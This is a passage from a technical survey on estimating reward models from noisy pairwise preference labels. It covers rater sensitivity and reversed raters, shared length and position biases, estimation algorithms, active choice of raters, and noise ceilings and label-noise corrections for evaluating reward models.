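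The starting gap doesn't have to be exactly zero. With a typical starting gap of 0.5, about what an ordinary network has in this test, at least 92% of runs were still correct in every mixture with a reliable majority. With a gap of 6, 16% of runs were correct with one reversed rater and 0% with one random rater. Varying the trajectory length from 10 to 200 steps made no difference once the learning rate was adjusted to match.

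They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and reversed raters in a group of ten, with 100 seeds each. When the reward started at zero, about 99% of runs were correct if reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. The success rate was near chance when the two were tied, and the learned reward was reversed when reversed raters outnumbered reliable ones. When training started from a large random reward, only 57% of runs were correct even with more reliable than reversed raters. A "reliable majority" in this condition means more reliable than reversed raters, not more than half of all raters, because random raters have little effect in either direction.

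All the raters in these tests supplied the same number of labels, so counting raters was enough. On a real platform, where label counts can differ, the result depends on the products n_k γ_k. One reversed rater with 500 labels would outweigh three reliable raters with 100 each, and the method would then invert the three reliable raters.

When the fourth rater opposed the three reliable raters more mildly, with a true sensitivity of −0.5 or −0.25, every run from a zero start was correct, and the fourth rater's estimated sensitivity was proportionally weaker. A rater who was reversed on a random half of the labels got an estimate near zero, and one who was reversed on a random quarter got a slightly positive estimate. These estimates make sense because such a rater's labels have no consistent direction to invert.

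### Training robots with a reversed rater

Hosseini and colleagues next added the method to PEBBLE, the reward-learning algorithm from the experiments on expertise. Three of the four simulated raters were reliable and one was reversed. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. Ordinary PEBBLE stayed near zero, as did MCP, which blends labelled pairs to reduce the effect of wrong labels. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, succeeded about half as often as their method. On a running task with a simulated cheetah, their method scored about 800, compared with 570 for the best of these alternatives. It also kept a high success rate at opening a door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

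When a random rater replaced the reversed one, all the methods learned the sweeping task and the differences between them shrank. Discarding or softening individual labels is a reasonable response to random mistakes, but it wastes the information in a consistently reversed rater's labels. RIME and MCP also do not use rater identities, so the comparison with a reversed rater mainly shows the value of recording them.

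On a walking task with five raters, a reversed rater was often more useful than a random one. With 500 labels from two reliable, two random and one reversed rater, the walker scored 533. Replacing the reversed rater with a third random one lowered the score to 263. The reversed rater led to a higher score in three of the four such comparisons, and the average gain across all four was 98 points. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 labels. Each score is an average of only five runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

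The method needed more than signed sensitivities to work well. A version that limited the sensitivities and scaled the largest to 1 levelled off at about 550 on the walking task, because the two random raters still disturbed the reward early in training. Giving extra weight to raters with larger sensitivities of either sign raised the score to about 950. A version with Crowd-BT's reversal formula reached about 850 but fell to about 700 near the end. However, the simulated raters followed the same sensitivity model that the method assumes, which favours the method.

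These results depend on a majority that the experimenters arranged. A developer who doesn't want to assume such a majority can check the finished reward against pairs whose order is known, such as a clear answer and gibberish. If the reward ranks 70% of such pairs correctly when its direction is right and 30% when it is reversed, a majority vote over 11 known pairs picks the wrong direction 8% of the time, and over 25 pairs less than 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of information when they start from known pairs. A developer can also use a trusted rater whose labels overlap with other people's, because fixing that rater's sensitivity as positive fixes the direction for everyone.

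### A bias that everyone shares

The last two rows of the opening table move a liking for length between the utilities and the biases. In general, we can pick any function g of the response, add it to the utility and subtract γ_k times its effect from rater k's bias:

γ_k(Δ + g₁ − g₂) + [bias_k − γ_k(g₁ − g₂)] = γ_k Δ + bias_k.

Here g₁ and g₂ are the values of g for the two responses, and bias_k is rater k's total bias towards the first. The function g could be length, politeness, agreement with the user's opinions or anything else we can measure from the response. The data therefore cannot distinguish a preference from a bias that all raters share in proportion to their sensitivities.

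We can still learn from labels how raters differ. Suppose three raters with a sensitivity of 1 have length coefficients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 per 100 words. If we move 0.3 per 100 words into the utility, the coefficients become −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. The third rater's coefficient is 0.4 higher than the second's in both versions, but in the second version the first two raters seem biased against long answers.

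The usual convention sets the average bias to zero, as in the second version. This assumes that the raters' biases cancel out, so whatever their judgments have in common must reflect quality. That is plausible for a varied set of people judging ages in photographs, but much less so for AI models trained on similar data, which may all overrate bullet points. BARP resolves the same ambiguity by assuming that groups do not differ in true skill. This can give the opposite answer, because it counts any tendency the raters share to favor or disfavor a group as bias.

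Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, measured how little the labels constrain a feature's coefficient. They fixed the coefficient at different values, refitted everything else each time and compared the log-likelihoods. The difference was 0.0000 in all 48 sets of comparisons by AI raters, and it did not change when the number of comparisons grew 26-fold.

Software can return a definite coefficient anyway, because it usually adds a prior that pulls parameters towards zero. Let φ_i be the apparent quality of response i, with the bias included, and x_i the value of the feature. With plentiful labels, Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that the estimate is

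c = Cov(φ, x) / (Var(x) + 1/(λNτ²)),

where N is the number of responses, and λ and τ set the strengths of the priors on quality and on c. In their main tests the last term was about 0.003, compared with a variance of about 0.25, so c was almost exactly the slope of apparent quality on the feature. In other words, the method treats nearly all of the association between quality and length as bias, on the assumption that true quality has nothing to do with length.

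One test was designed so that this assumption held. The responses were short texts about the Moon, assembled from true and false statements, and half of them had wordy clauses that added no facts. For five AI raters that favored the extra clauses, the correction added 0.20 to 0.32 to the share of the five best texts that the ranking found. On real news summaries, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the share of top summaries that the ranking found fell from 0.52 to 0.43 with the correction. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and the feature exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across settings.

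### Breaking the tie between bias and preference

Position bias is easy to distinguish from preferences about the responses themselves, because no function of the response alone can reproduce a preference for the left side of the screen. Showing each pair in both orders is enough to separate the two. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that even the direction of position bias differed between models, with DeepSeek-chat strongly favouring the second response and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first.

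For other features, we can imitate this by writing the same content in two ways. In one experiment, AI raters received a terse and a wordy version of each text, and both versions shared one quality parameter. When a rater compares the two versions, quality cancels and only the effect of the wording remains. Changing the wording coefficient by up to 1 in either direction changed the log-likelihood by up to 10.8 with 8 texts in two versions each, and by up to 172.7 with 40 texts.

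The design relies on the two versions being equally good. If readers find the extra clauses helpful, the coefficient still correctly measures how the clauses affect choices, but it should not be called a bias. The result also depends on the kind of rewriting. GPT-4o-mini preferred the wordier version in every pair with equal content, but it penalised obvious filler. The test suggested earlier for length bias, padding answers with repetition, would therefore have missed this rater's preference for text that only sounds substantial.

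A second approach is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In 6,000 trials with 10 or more trusted labels, Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that this rule never applied a harmful correction. The trials came from only 60 sets of responses, however, so the true rate of harmful corrections per set could still be as high as 6%. With 40 trusted labels, the rule applied a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

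The result then depends on where the trusted labels come from. Xu, Zeng and colleagues suggest using a few human comparisons or a stronger AI rater. But in a data set ranked by GPT-4, longer answers tended to rank higher because GPT-4 rewards detail. If the stronger rater shares the weaker one's bias, its labels will make the bias look like quality.

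## Estimating utilities and rater parameters together

Even when the labels are enough to determine every rater's sensitivity, we still need a way to compute it. Most methods alternate between estimating the utilities and estimating the sensitivities, as Dawid and Skene did with true labels and error rates.

### Two easy problems that make a hard one

Under the sensitivity model, a label whose winner leads by d in utility adds −log σ(γ_k d) to the loss. This term is convex in γ_k d, which is linear in the utilities when the sensitivities are fixed and linear in the sensitivities when the utilities are fixed. The loss is therefore convex in either set when the other is fixed, so minimizing over one set at a time can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest point for that set. Jin and colleagues prove both convexity results for any noise whose density has a concave logarithm, which includes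 normal and Gumbel noise.

When the rater's sensitivity γ and the utility gap Δ are both estimated, the loss depends on their product and is no longer convex. Suppose a rater picks the better response in a pair 98.2% of the time, so γΔ should be 4. A sensitivity of 4 with a gap of 1 fits perfectly, and so does a sensitivity of 1 with a gap of 4. Halfway between these solutions, both numbers are 2.5, so their product is 6.25 and the model predicts 99.8%, which fits worse. In a convex problem, the halfway point can't be worse than both ends. Fixing the unit of utility rules out one of the two solutions, but a sensitivity of −4 with a gap of −1 also fits perfectly. Halfway between this reversed solution and the original, both numbers are zero and the model predicts 50%. An optimizer that only moves to lower loss won't cross that point, so it ends up on whichever side it started.

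Crowd-BT is even harder to estimate, because its loss isn't convex in the utilities even when we know every agreement probability. The loss flattens as a label becomes very surprising, which a convex loss can't do.

### Alternating gradient descent

Jin and colleagues' algorithm alternates small gradient descent steps in the utilities and the sensitivities, shifting the utilities to sum to zero after each utility step. When rater k, with sensitivity γ_k, labels as the winner an item whose utility exceeds the loser's by d, the step in the winner's utility is proportional to γ_k σ(−γ_k d), and the step in the rater's sensitivity is proportional to d σ(−γ_k d). A label that agrees with the current ranking therefore raises the rater's sensitivity, and one that contradicts it lowers it. All sensitivities start at 1 and all utilities start equal, so the first utility step weights all raters equally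 and follows the majority.

They also prove a bound on the error. Let n be the number of items, m the number of raters and N the total number of labels, with the same number from each rater. Stars mark the true values. After T rounds with Gumbel noise, with probability at least 1 − 1/n,

‖r − r\*‖² + ‖γ − γ\*‖² ≤ R²ρ^T + Λ n² log(4mn²)/N.

The first term is the error from stopping early. R limits how far the starting values may be from the true ones, and the term shrinks by a constant factor in every round because ρ is below 1. The second term is the error from having finitely many labels, and Λ is a constant that depends on the true parameters. Doubling the number of labels halves this error, and keeping it the same with twice as many items takes about four times as many labels. With one rater, this term matches the best bound that Jin and colleagues knew for ordinary Bradley-Terry.

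The bound applies only if the algorithm starts close to the true values, with R at most half the smallest true sensitivity. In the simulations with sensitivities of 10 and 0.25, this limit is 0.125, but the algorithm started about 16 away from the true values. The error still fell at a steady rate in the simulations without adversaries, so the condition seems much stricter than necessary. Jin and colleagues leave to future work the problem of finding a starting point that provably meets it.

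### Turning each step into least squares

Gradient descent also needs a step size, and a bad choice makes it slow or unstable. Shejole and colleagues avoid the choice with an expectation-maximisation method. They use a device from Bayesian statistics that gives each label an extra hidden variable ω, which follows a Pólya-Gamma distribution. Writing z for γ_k d, the probability of the label becomes

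σ(z) = ½ e^(z/2) × the average of e^(−ωz²/2) over ω.

If we knew ω, the label's log-probability would be z/2 − ωz²/2 plus a constant, which is a parabola in z. We don't know ω, so the expectation step replaces it with its expected value under the current estimates:

κ = tanh(z/2)/(2z), or 1/4 when z = 0.

Completing the square turns each parabola into −½κ(z − 1/(2κ))² plus a constant. Each label therefore asks for a z close to 1/(2κ), with weight κ, and the maximisation step is a least-squares problem. For fixed sensitivities, solving a system of linear equations gives the utilities. For fixed utilities, each sensitivity has a formula, with both sums running over rater k's labels:

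γ_k = Σd / (2 Σκd²).

Suppose the utilities are fixed and a rater judges ten pairs, each with a utility gap of 1, and gets eight right. Then d is 1 eight times and −1 twice, so Σd = 6 and Σd² = 10. If the current sensitivity is 1.2, κ is tanh(0.6)/2.4 = 0.224, and the update gives 6/(20 × 0.224) = 1.34. The next two rounds give 1.375 and 1.383, and the estimate converges to 1.386, where σ(γ) = 0.8, the rater's success rate. Each round removes about three quarters of the remaining error.

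Like Dawid and Skene's algorithm, the method never lowers the likelihood but can stop at a solution that isn't the best. Shejole and colleagues prove that every local optimum within each maximisation step is close to the best one, but only under conditions far from those of real data. The utilities must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so a rater with a sensitivity of 1, the highest the theorem allows, would pick the better response at most 55% of the time. The number of labels must also grow with the number of raters times the number of items. For the photographs of faces, that product is about 37 million, but the data set has only 250,249 labels.

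On real data, the main benefit of the method is speed.

| Method | Photographs, accuracy | Time | Reading difficulty, accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 0.9 s | 68.04% | 1.4 s |
| Sensitivity model, gradient descent | 79.20% | 83 s | 69.53% | 78 s |
| Sensitivity model, Pólya-Gamma | 79.21% | 6.6 s | 69.59% | 8.3 s |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 138 s | 70.02% | 84 s |

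The two ways of fitting the sensitivity model are almost equally accurate, as they should be, but the new one is 9 to 13 times faster.

In simulations with 100 items, 500 raters and sensitivities spread evenly between −1 and 1, the pooled model ranked the items poorly whether it had 2,000 labels or 100,000, because labels from raters with negative sensitivities cancelled those from raters with positive ones. The methods with rater parameters did well across that range. When all the sensitivities lay between 0 and 1, the pooled model did better than those methods on the smallest data sets. With 2,000 labels, each rater supplies only four, so an estimate of a rater's sensitivity is mostly noise.

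### Raters with few labels

If a rater has labelled only one pair and got it right, their best-fitting sensitivity is infinite. Partial pooling is a compromise between fitting each rater separately and giving every rater the same sensitivity, which would hide their differences. It assumes that sensitivities are spread around a group average and pulls each estimate towards that average, more strongly for raters with fewer labels. The average and the spread can be estimated from all the raters' labels.

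Shejole and colleagues use a simpler rule, which pulls every sensitivity towards zero, the value for a rater who guesses. With their default setting, the update becomes

γ_k = ½Σd / (Σκd² + 1).

The table compares the two rules on pairs with a gap of 1. The last column assumes that the group's sensitivities are normally distributed with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4.

| Rater's record | Own labels only | Pulled towards zero | Pulled towards the average |
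|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 right out of 1 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 8 right out of 10 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 80 right out of 100 | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.23 |

The rules differ most for new raters. Pulling towards zero treats them as probably guessing. This is sensible on a platform with many bots, but it wastes good labels if most raters are careful. Pulling towards the average works badly when the raters form two distinct groups, like the game players in Paun and colleagues' data. *PEBS* uses the same kind of pull to calibrate a trained reward model's scores for each rater.

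Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, apply the idea to careless raters. Their model, BBQ, is FactorBT without the bias term: rater k judges by utility with probability q_k and otherwise flips a coin. Each round computes the probability w that a given label was a real judgment, then updates

q_k = (Σw + α − 1) / (n_k + α + β − 2),

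where n_k is the rater's number of labels. The constants α and β act like α − 1 imaginary judgments and β − 1 imaginary guesses. With α = 9 and β = 3, a rater with ten labels and Σw = 5 gets 13/20 = 0.65 instead of 0.5. With 100 labels and Σw = 50, the estimate is 0.53.

BBQ was tested on comparisons of compressed images labeled by both screened and unscreened raters. The labels were resampled many times to count how often each method ranked the same item first as it did on the full data.

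| Raters | Pooled Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Unscreened | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |
| Both | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |

This test measures stability, so a method that always returned the same wrong item would score 100%. But correctness could also be checked on the full set of unscreened labels, where the reference image should have ranked first and only BBQ ranked it first.

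The full rankings differed much less. With both groups of raters, Kendall's tau was 0.927 for BBQ and about 0.924 for the other two methods. With screened raters, Crowd-BT had the highest tau, 0.917 compared with 0.913 for BBQ. Aczel and colleagues conclude that modelling rater quality helps little when all raters are good. It also helps little when each rater supplies only a few comparisons, because BBQ then can't distinguish good raters from bad ones.

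### Predicting sensitivity from a rater's profile

Another way to handle raters with few labels is to predict their sensitivity from recorded facts about them. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, write a rater's sensitivity as a weighted sum of facts x, such as age, education and experience with chatbots:

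γ(x) = x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + …

Fixing the first weight at 1 sets the unit and direction of utility. The utility is also a weighted sum, and a language model computes its features from the prompt and response. The preference model can predict a sensitivity for someone who has never labelled anything, but it always predicts the same sensitivity for two raters with the same profile.

The loss is again convex in each set of weights separately but not in both together, so they fit the model by alternating gradient descent. Their error bound has the same two parts as Jin and colleagues', one from stopping after finitely many steps and one from having finitely many labels. It also requires starting values close to the true weights.

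The paper's main contribution is a confidence interval for each response's utility. The interval is wider when we have to estimate the raters' sensitivities than when we know them. Suppose two raters each label the same pair 100 times, the utility gap Δ is 1, and both sensitivities are 1. If we know both sensitivities, the standard error of the gap is 0.16. If we know only the first rater's, we can estimate only the product γ₂Δ from the second rater's labels, so the standard error is 0.23, the same as without the second rater. When the two raters label many of the same pairs, the loss of precision is smaller because the second rater still has only one unknown sensitivity.

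In general, let I be the information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves around the true parameters. Use u for the utility parameters and s for the sensitivity parameters. The information left about the utilities is

I_uu − I_us I_ss⁻¹ I_su.

The subtracted part is the information that a change in the sensitivities could explain equally well. Without the subtraction, the intervals would be too narrow.

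Liu and colleagues checked the intervals in simulations with three utility parameters and two sensitivity parameters. Their 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true values 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time with 200, 400 and 600 labels. For the utilities of four particular responses, coverage was between 91.7% and 94.3% with 200 labels and about 95% with 600, so those intervals were slightly too narrow in small samples. The true parameters all lay between 0.25 and 0.5, but the average interval was 2.5 wide with 200 labels and 1.3 wide with 600, so a typical interval would include zero even with 600 labels.

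### Who counts as a sensitive rater

They then fitted the model to the PRISM conversations. Turning scores into comparisons gave 42,306 pairs from about 1,500 raters. The language model supplied 2,048 features for each response, and each rater's profile had 38.

Compared with the baseline group for each characteristic, sensitivity was 0.283 higher for raters aged 55 to 64, 0.203 higher for raters somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.079 lower for raters unsure whether they had used a language model directly. Fluency in English added only 0.009. This effect is statistically significant by Liu and colleagues' intervals, but for a rater with a sensitivity of 1 and a pair with a gap of 1, it would raise the chance of picking the better response from 73.1% to 73.3%.

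The intervals for these effects are probably too narrow. The interval for fluency, 0.004 to 0.014, comes from a formula that treats all the labels as independent, but each rater supplied about 28 pairs on average, and pairs built from the same set of scores share responses. The difference between age groups could also reflect differences in taste rather than consistency.

### Using the uncertainty

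With an interval for each utility, we can call a comparison between two chatbots a tie when the interval for the gap between their utilities includes zero. Liu and colleagues had two small chatbots, Zephyr and Dolly, answer 805 prompts. On one prompt, the estimated utilities were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the gap ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so they called it a tie. On another, Zephyr's cocktail recipe scored 1.445 and Dolly's answer, which drifted into unrelated messages, scored −0.101. The interval for that gap ran from 0.38 to 2.71, so Zephyr won. Counting ties as half a win, Zephyr's win rate was 50.373%, or six more wins than losses. Liu and colleagues present this only to illustrate the method.

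There were probably too many ties. The interval's width was calculated by adding the variances of the two utility estimates, on the grounds that the answers came from different chatbots. But both estimates use the same fitted weights, so when two answers have similar features, most of the error is common to both and cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The correct interval would then be narrower, and fewer pairs would count as ties.

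The second application is best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks one. Choosing the answer with the highest estimate favours answers that the model happens to overrate. The cautious version instead chooses the answer with the highest lower confidence limit. Suppose one answer has an estimate of 2.0 and a standard error of 0.8, and another has an estimate of 1.7 and a standard error of 0.2. Their lower 95% limits are 0.4 and 1.3, so the cautious version picks the second.

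Liu and colleagues tried both rules on the same 805 prompts, with up to 128 answers each, and scored the chosen answers with Eurus-RM-7B, a separate and larger reward model. They compared the rules under plain best-of-N and three variants, at five values of N. The variants adjust for an answer's length or for its distance from the chatbot's usual answers. The cautious rule did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The table shows the average scores for plain best-of-N.

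| Answers per prompt | Highest estimate | Highest lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The gain is consistent but small, between 0.7% and 2.2%. Scores in both columns also fall after 40 answers. Having more answers to choose from should help, so the selected answers must increasingly have been ones that the reward model scored too highly, and caution did little to prevent this. One variant, which penalises distance from the usual answers, scored 387 with 20 answers and no caution. Both rules used the same reward model, so the experiment measures the value of caution but not whether modelling the raters improved the reward model.

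### Learning expertise along with a neural network

When a neural network computes the utilities, the problem is no longer convex even with the sensitivities held fixed, so the guarantees above don't apply. Experiments on whether rater parameters still help have had mixed results.

*REALM* (2026) trains a language model on labels from several raters while estimating one expertise number for each rater, without seeing any correct answers. The tasks are multiple-choice questions rather than comparisons. The estimates ranked the raters correctly in all 15 combinations of data set and rater group in the main test. On four data sets with more than two options, the estimates for reliable raters, whose true expertise was 0.9, were between 0.81 and 0.99. On the one data set with two options, the estimate for a reliable rater was only 0.28. With two options, a guess is right half the time, so a right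 answer is weaker evidence that the rater knew it. Comparisons also have two options, which suggests that estimates learned with a reward model may rank raters correctly but badly understate their reliability.

*PrefMoE* (2026) sends comparisons to several specialised sub-networks instead of estimating a number for each rater. On simulated movement tasks, its advantage over a single-network model was negligible when the labels came from 10 raters and large when the same number of labels came from 100. The gap grew because the single network's score fell sharply as raters were added, while PrefMoE's hardly changed.

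In an earlier experiment, described in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020), a robot inferred what simulated people wanted by watching them perform a task. When it assumed that an unskilled person was highly skilled, it could mistake their errors for preferences, and its choices then served them worse.

### Choosing which rater to ask

The labels so far have been given, but a platform that can choose its raters may learn more from the same budget. Daniels-Koch and Freedman always asked the most sensitive rater available. Barnett and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, instead asked the rater whose next answer was expected to most reduce the error in the estimated utilities.

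This rule sometimes picks a noisier rater. Suppose we know that A is better than B, and the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A rater with a sensitivity of 50 will choose A in either case, so the answer doesn't help us distinguish the two gaps. A rater with a sensitivity of 1 chooses B 27% of the time if the gap is 1 and 5% of the time if it is 3. If that rater chooses B, the probability that the gap is 1 rises from 50% to 85%.

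Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, extend the problem to deciding when to ask a rater as well as which rater to ask. At each step, their system either acts on what it has learned so far or pays to ask a rater about a random pair. It plans several steps ahead, rather than one question ahead as Barnett and colleagues' rule does, and weighs the cost of each question against the better decisions it might allow.

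In the main test, the system recommends conferences to a student and learns which kinds of paper are relevant by asking three professors, with sensitivities of 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 20 versions of the task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, the system earned more when it chose which professor to ask than when one was assigned at random. With random assignment, it typically failed to work out which conference was best. Choosing the professor also earned more than methods that ask questions for a fixed period and then stop, but those methods always asked the professor with a sensitivity of 0.01, whose answers are barely better than chance.

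Freedman and colleagues say that this professor can be more informative than the near-perfect one. That is true in principle but impractical with these numbers. Changing a paper's utility from 8 to 6, which changes the best recommendation in their example, moves the professor's choice probability by half a percentage point, and detecting that shift takes about 40,000 answers. A rater with a sensitivity closer to 1 would be far more useful than either professor.

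In a second experiment, a simulated vaccine trial, the "raters" were COVID-19 tests: a symptom survey ($1.20), an antigen test ($42) and a laboratory test ($62). The planning system identified the best vaccine with few tests. Vaccinating at random without testing anyone scored slightly higher during the trial because it avoided the cost of testing, but it did not identify the best vaccine.

The system needs estimates of the raters' sensitivities. Freedman and colleagues suggest asking every rater about the same pair many times and comparing the log-odds of their answers. The pair has to be difficult enough for every rater to make some mistakes, because the estimated sensitivity of a rater who always gives the same answer would be infinite.

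In the simulations in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choosing the right comparison mattered more than choosing the right rater. The 2026 statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore treats choosing the comparison and the rater as a single decision, and notes that many methods still assume a rater is equally expert on every subject.

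Choosing comparisons well also depends on a reasonable model of the raters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods that pick the most informative comparisons and treat all labels as coming from one person. The paper's own method learned efficiently on most of 12 tasks when the labels were simulated from a single flawless rater. With labels from a real crowd, every method predicted the preferences poorly, and none did better than picking comparisons at random. The paper suggests that the crowd may have held several different preferences.

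## Scoring a reward model against noisy labels

To check whether a reward model matches raters' preferences, a developer can test how well it predicts the next label, ranks responses by utility, or recovers the sizes of the utility gaps. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. If the true gap between two responses is 0.2 and a reward model estimates it at 2, the order is right, but the model predicts that the better response will win 88% of the time when the true probability is 55%. Even a model with the exact gap can't be expected to predict more than 55% of the labels on that pair correctly.

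*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that, for utilities that are weighted sums of features, the order of a pair and the size of its utility gap also differ in how hard they are to learn. If raters never make mistakes, a modest number of random pairs is enough to learn the order of most other pairs. With Bradley-Terry or Thurstone noise, no method can do this efficiently for every possible collection of pairs, because the pairs might all be so close in utility that their labels are nearly random. Recovering the weights can take an impractical number of random pairs even without mistakes, since an error-free label is the same for a gap of 0.2 as for a gap of 3. Recovering them becomes feasible if the learner can choose which pairs to ask about.

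### The noise ceiling

Let p be the probability that a rater prefers the first of two responses. A reward model that scores the first response higher matches the label with probability p, and one that scores the second higher matches it with probability 1 − p. The larger of these is the best any reward model can do on that pair, and under the sensitivity model it equals σ(γ|Δ|). The highest expected pair accuracy, called the noise ceiling, is therefore

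noise ceiling = average of σ(γ|Δ|) over the test labels.

The table works this out for a test set with equal numbers of pairs at three utility gaps.

| Utility gap | Raters with γ = 1 | Raters with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| Average | 74.4% | 65.5% |

A perfect reward model would score 74.4% with the first group of raters and 65.5% with the second. A developer who switched from the first group to the second might wrongly conclude that the reward model had got worse. Ceilings this low are common in simulations. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, which puts the ceiling at about 66%.

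With real raters we don't know the utilities, so we have to estimate the ceiling from pairs with several labels. The obvious estimate, the average share of labels on the majority side, is too high because some of the majority's lead is due to chance. With one label per pair, it would always be 100%. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that on average the estimate is never too low. With m labels per pair, their bound on the bias shrinks like 1/m for lopsided pairs but only like 1/√m for evenly split ones, so a test set with mostly close pairs needs many labels per pair.

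We can get an estimate that errs in the other direction by leaving out one label at a time and checking whether it matches the majority of the rest. That majority is just another way of predicting a label, so it can't beat the ceiling. In the example with γ = 1, the two estimates would average:

| Labels per pair | Left-out label matches the rest | Labels on the majority side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.4% | 83.7% |
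| 10 | 72.2% | 77.3% |

The true ceiling, 74.4%, lies between them.

A ceiling applies only to the raters and conditions that produced it. Ushio and colleagues describe an image-recognition model that beat its estimated ceiling. The ceiling came from people who had labelled shrunken photographs, while the test labels were based on the full-size originals. For chatbot answers, the repeated labels used to estimate the ceiling should come from the same kind of raters as the test labels, with the same instructions.

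### Why rater agreement is not the ceiling

A reward model can agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other, because both raters make random errors while the model can pick the better response every time. Many papers nevertheless use the agreement rate between two raters as the limit for a model. Two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lower than the ceiling unless the pair is a toss-up or the raters are unanimous. In the example, they agree on 67.4% of pairs.

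Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed that a model can agree with raters more than the raters agree with each other. They trained a simple classifier on labels from two simulated raters. On Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, the classifier scored about 0.35 against the raters' labels, while the raters scored 0.16 against each other. The classifier could still score higher when the raters had different thresholds, but it scored lower in some settings where it lacked information that the raters used.

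Agreement does put limits on the ceiling. If A is the agreement rate and each label is an independent draw, then

A ≤ noise ceiling ≤ ½(1 + √(2A − 1)).

The ceiling equals A if raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and it reaches the upper limit if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound and concludes that its model, which scored 65.68%, had closed most of the gap to it. But the highest accuracy a model could reach against a single expert's labels could be anywhere from 71.4% to 82.7%. If the test labels were majority votes of the three experts, it could be as high as 92%. The paper attributes most of the remaining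 error to ambiguous pairs, but the agreement rate doesn't establish that.

Agreement varies widely by task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time, and an AI rater matched their majority vote 72.0% of the time. A majority vote is less noisy than one person's label, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In a fairer test, the AI rater replaced one person at a time. In 84.1% of comparisons, it agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the person it replaced.

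*TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people comparing chatbot answers, compared with 60–75% in earlier data sets. AI raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which could partly reflect shared biases. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) also reports about 80% agreement for legal answers, but it checked only 5% of its 1,331 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

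The same person may choose differently when repeating a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to their own questions, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for answers they had first called much better and 58.6% for those they had called slightly better. We would expect this difference if errors depend on the utility gap, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance.

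The paper then tested reward models only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference. Existing reward models averaged 58.8% accuracy, and a model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. If the retest rate of 73.9% is typical, a model that captured each person's tastes perfectly would score roughly 74% to 85%. The existing models mispredicted about 41% of the labels, and inconsistent raters could account for roughly 15 to 26 of those 41 percentage points. Leaving out the close pairs raises the highest achievable accuracy, so these scores aren't comparable with scores on all pairs.

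### Correcting for wrong labels

If raters reverse labels at a fixed rate, we can recover the share of pairs that a reward model orders correctly. Call this share A, and suppose every label has probability η of naming the better response, whatever the gap. The reward model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its observed pair accuracy is

A_obs = ηA + (1 − η)(1 − A).

Solving for A gives

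A = (A_obs − (1 − η)) / (2η − 1).

With η = 0.8, a reward model that matches 68% of the labels orders 0.48/0.6 = 80% of the pairs correctly.

This is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen correction from medical testing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction for raters whose two kinds of error have different rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI raters and adds confidence intervals. In one of its examples, the rater accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A chatbot that is right 50% of the time then appears to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84%.

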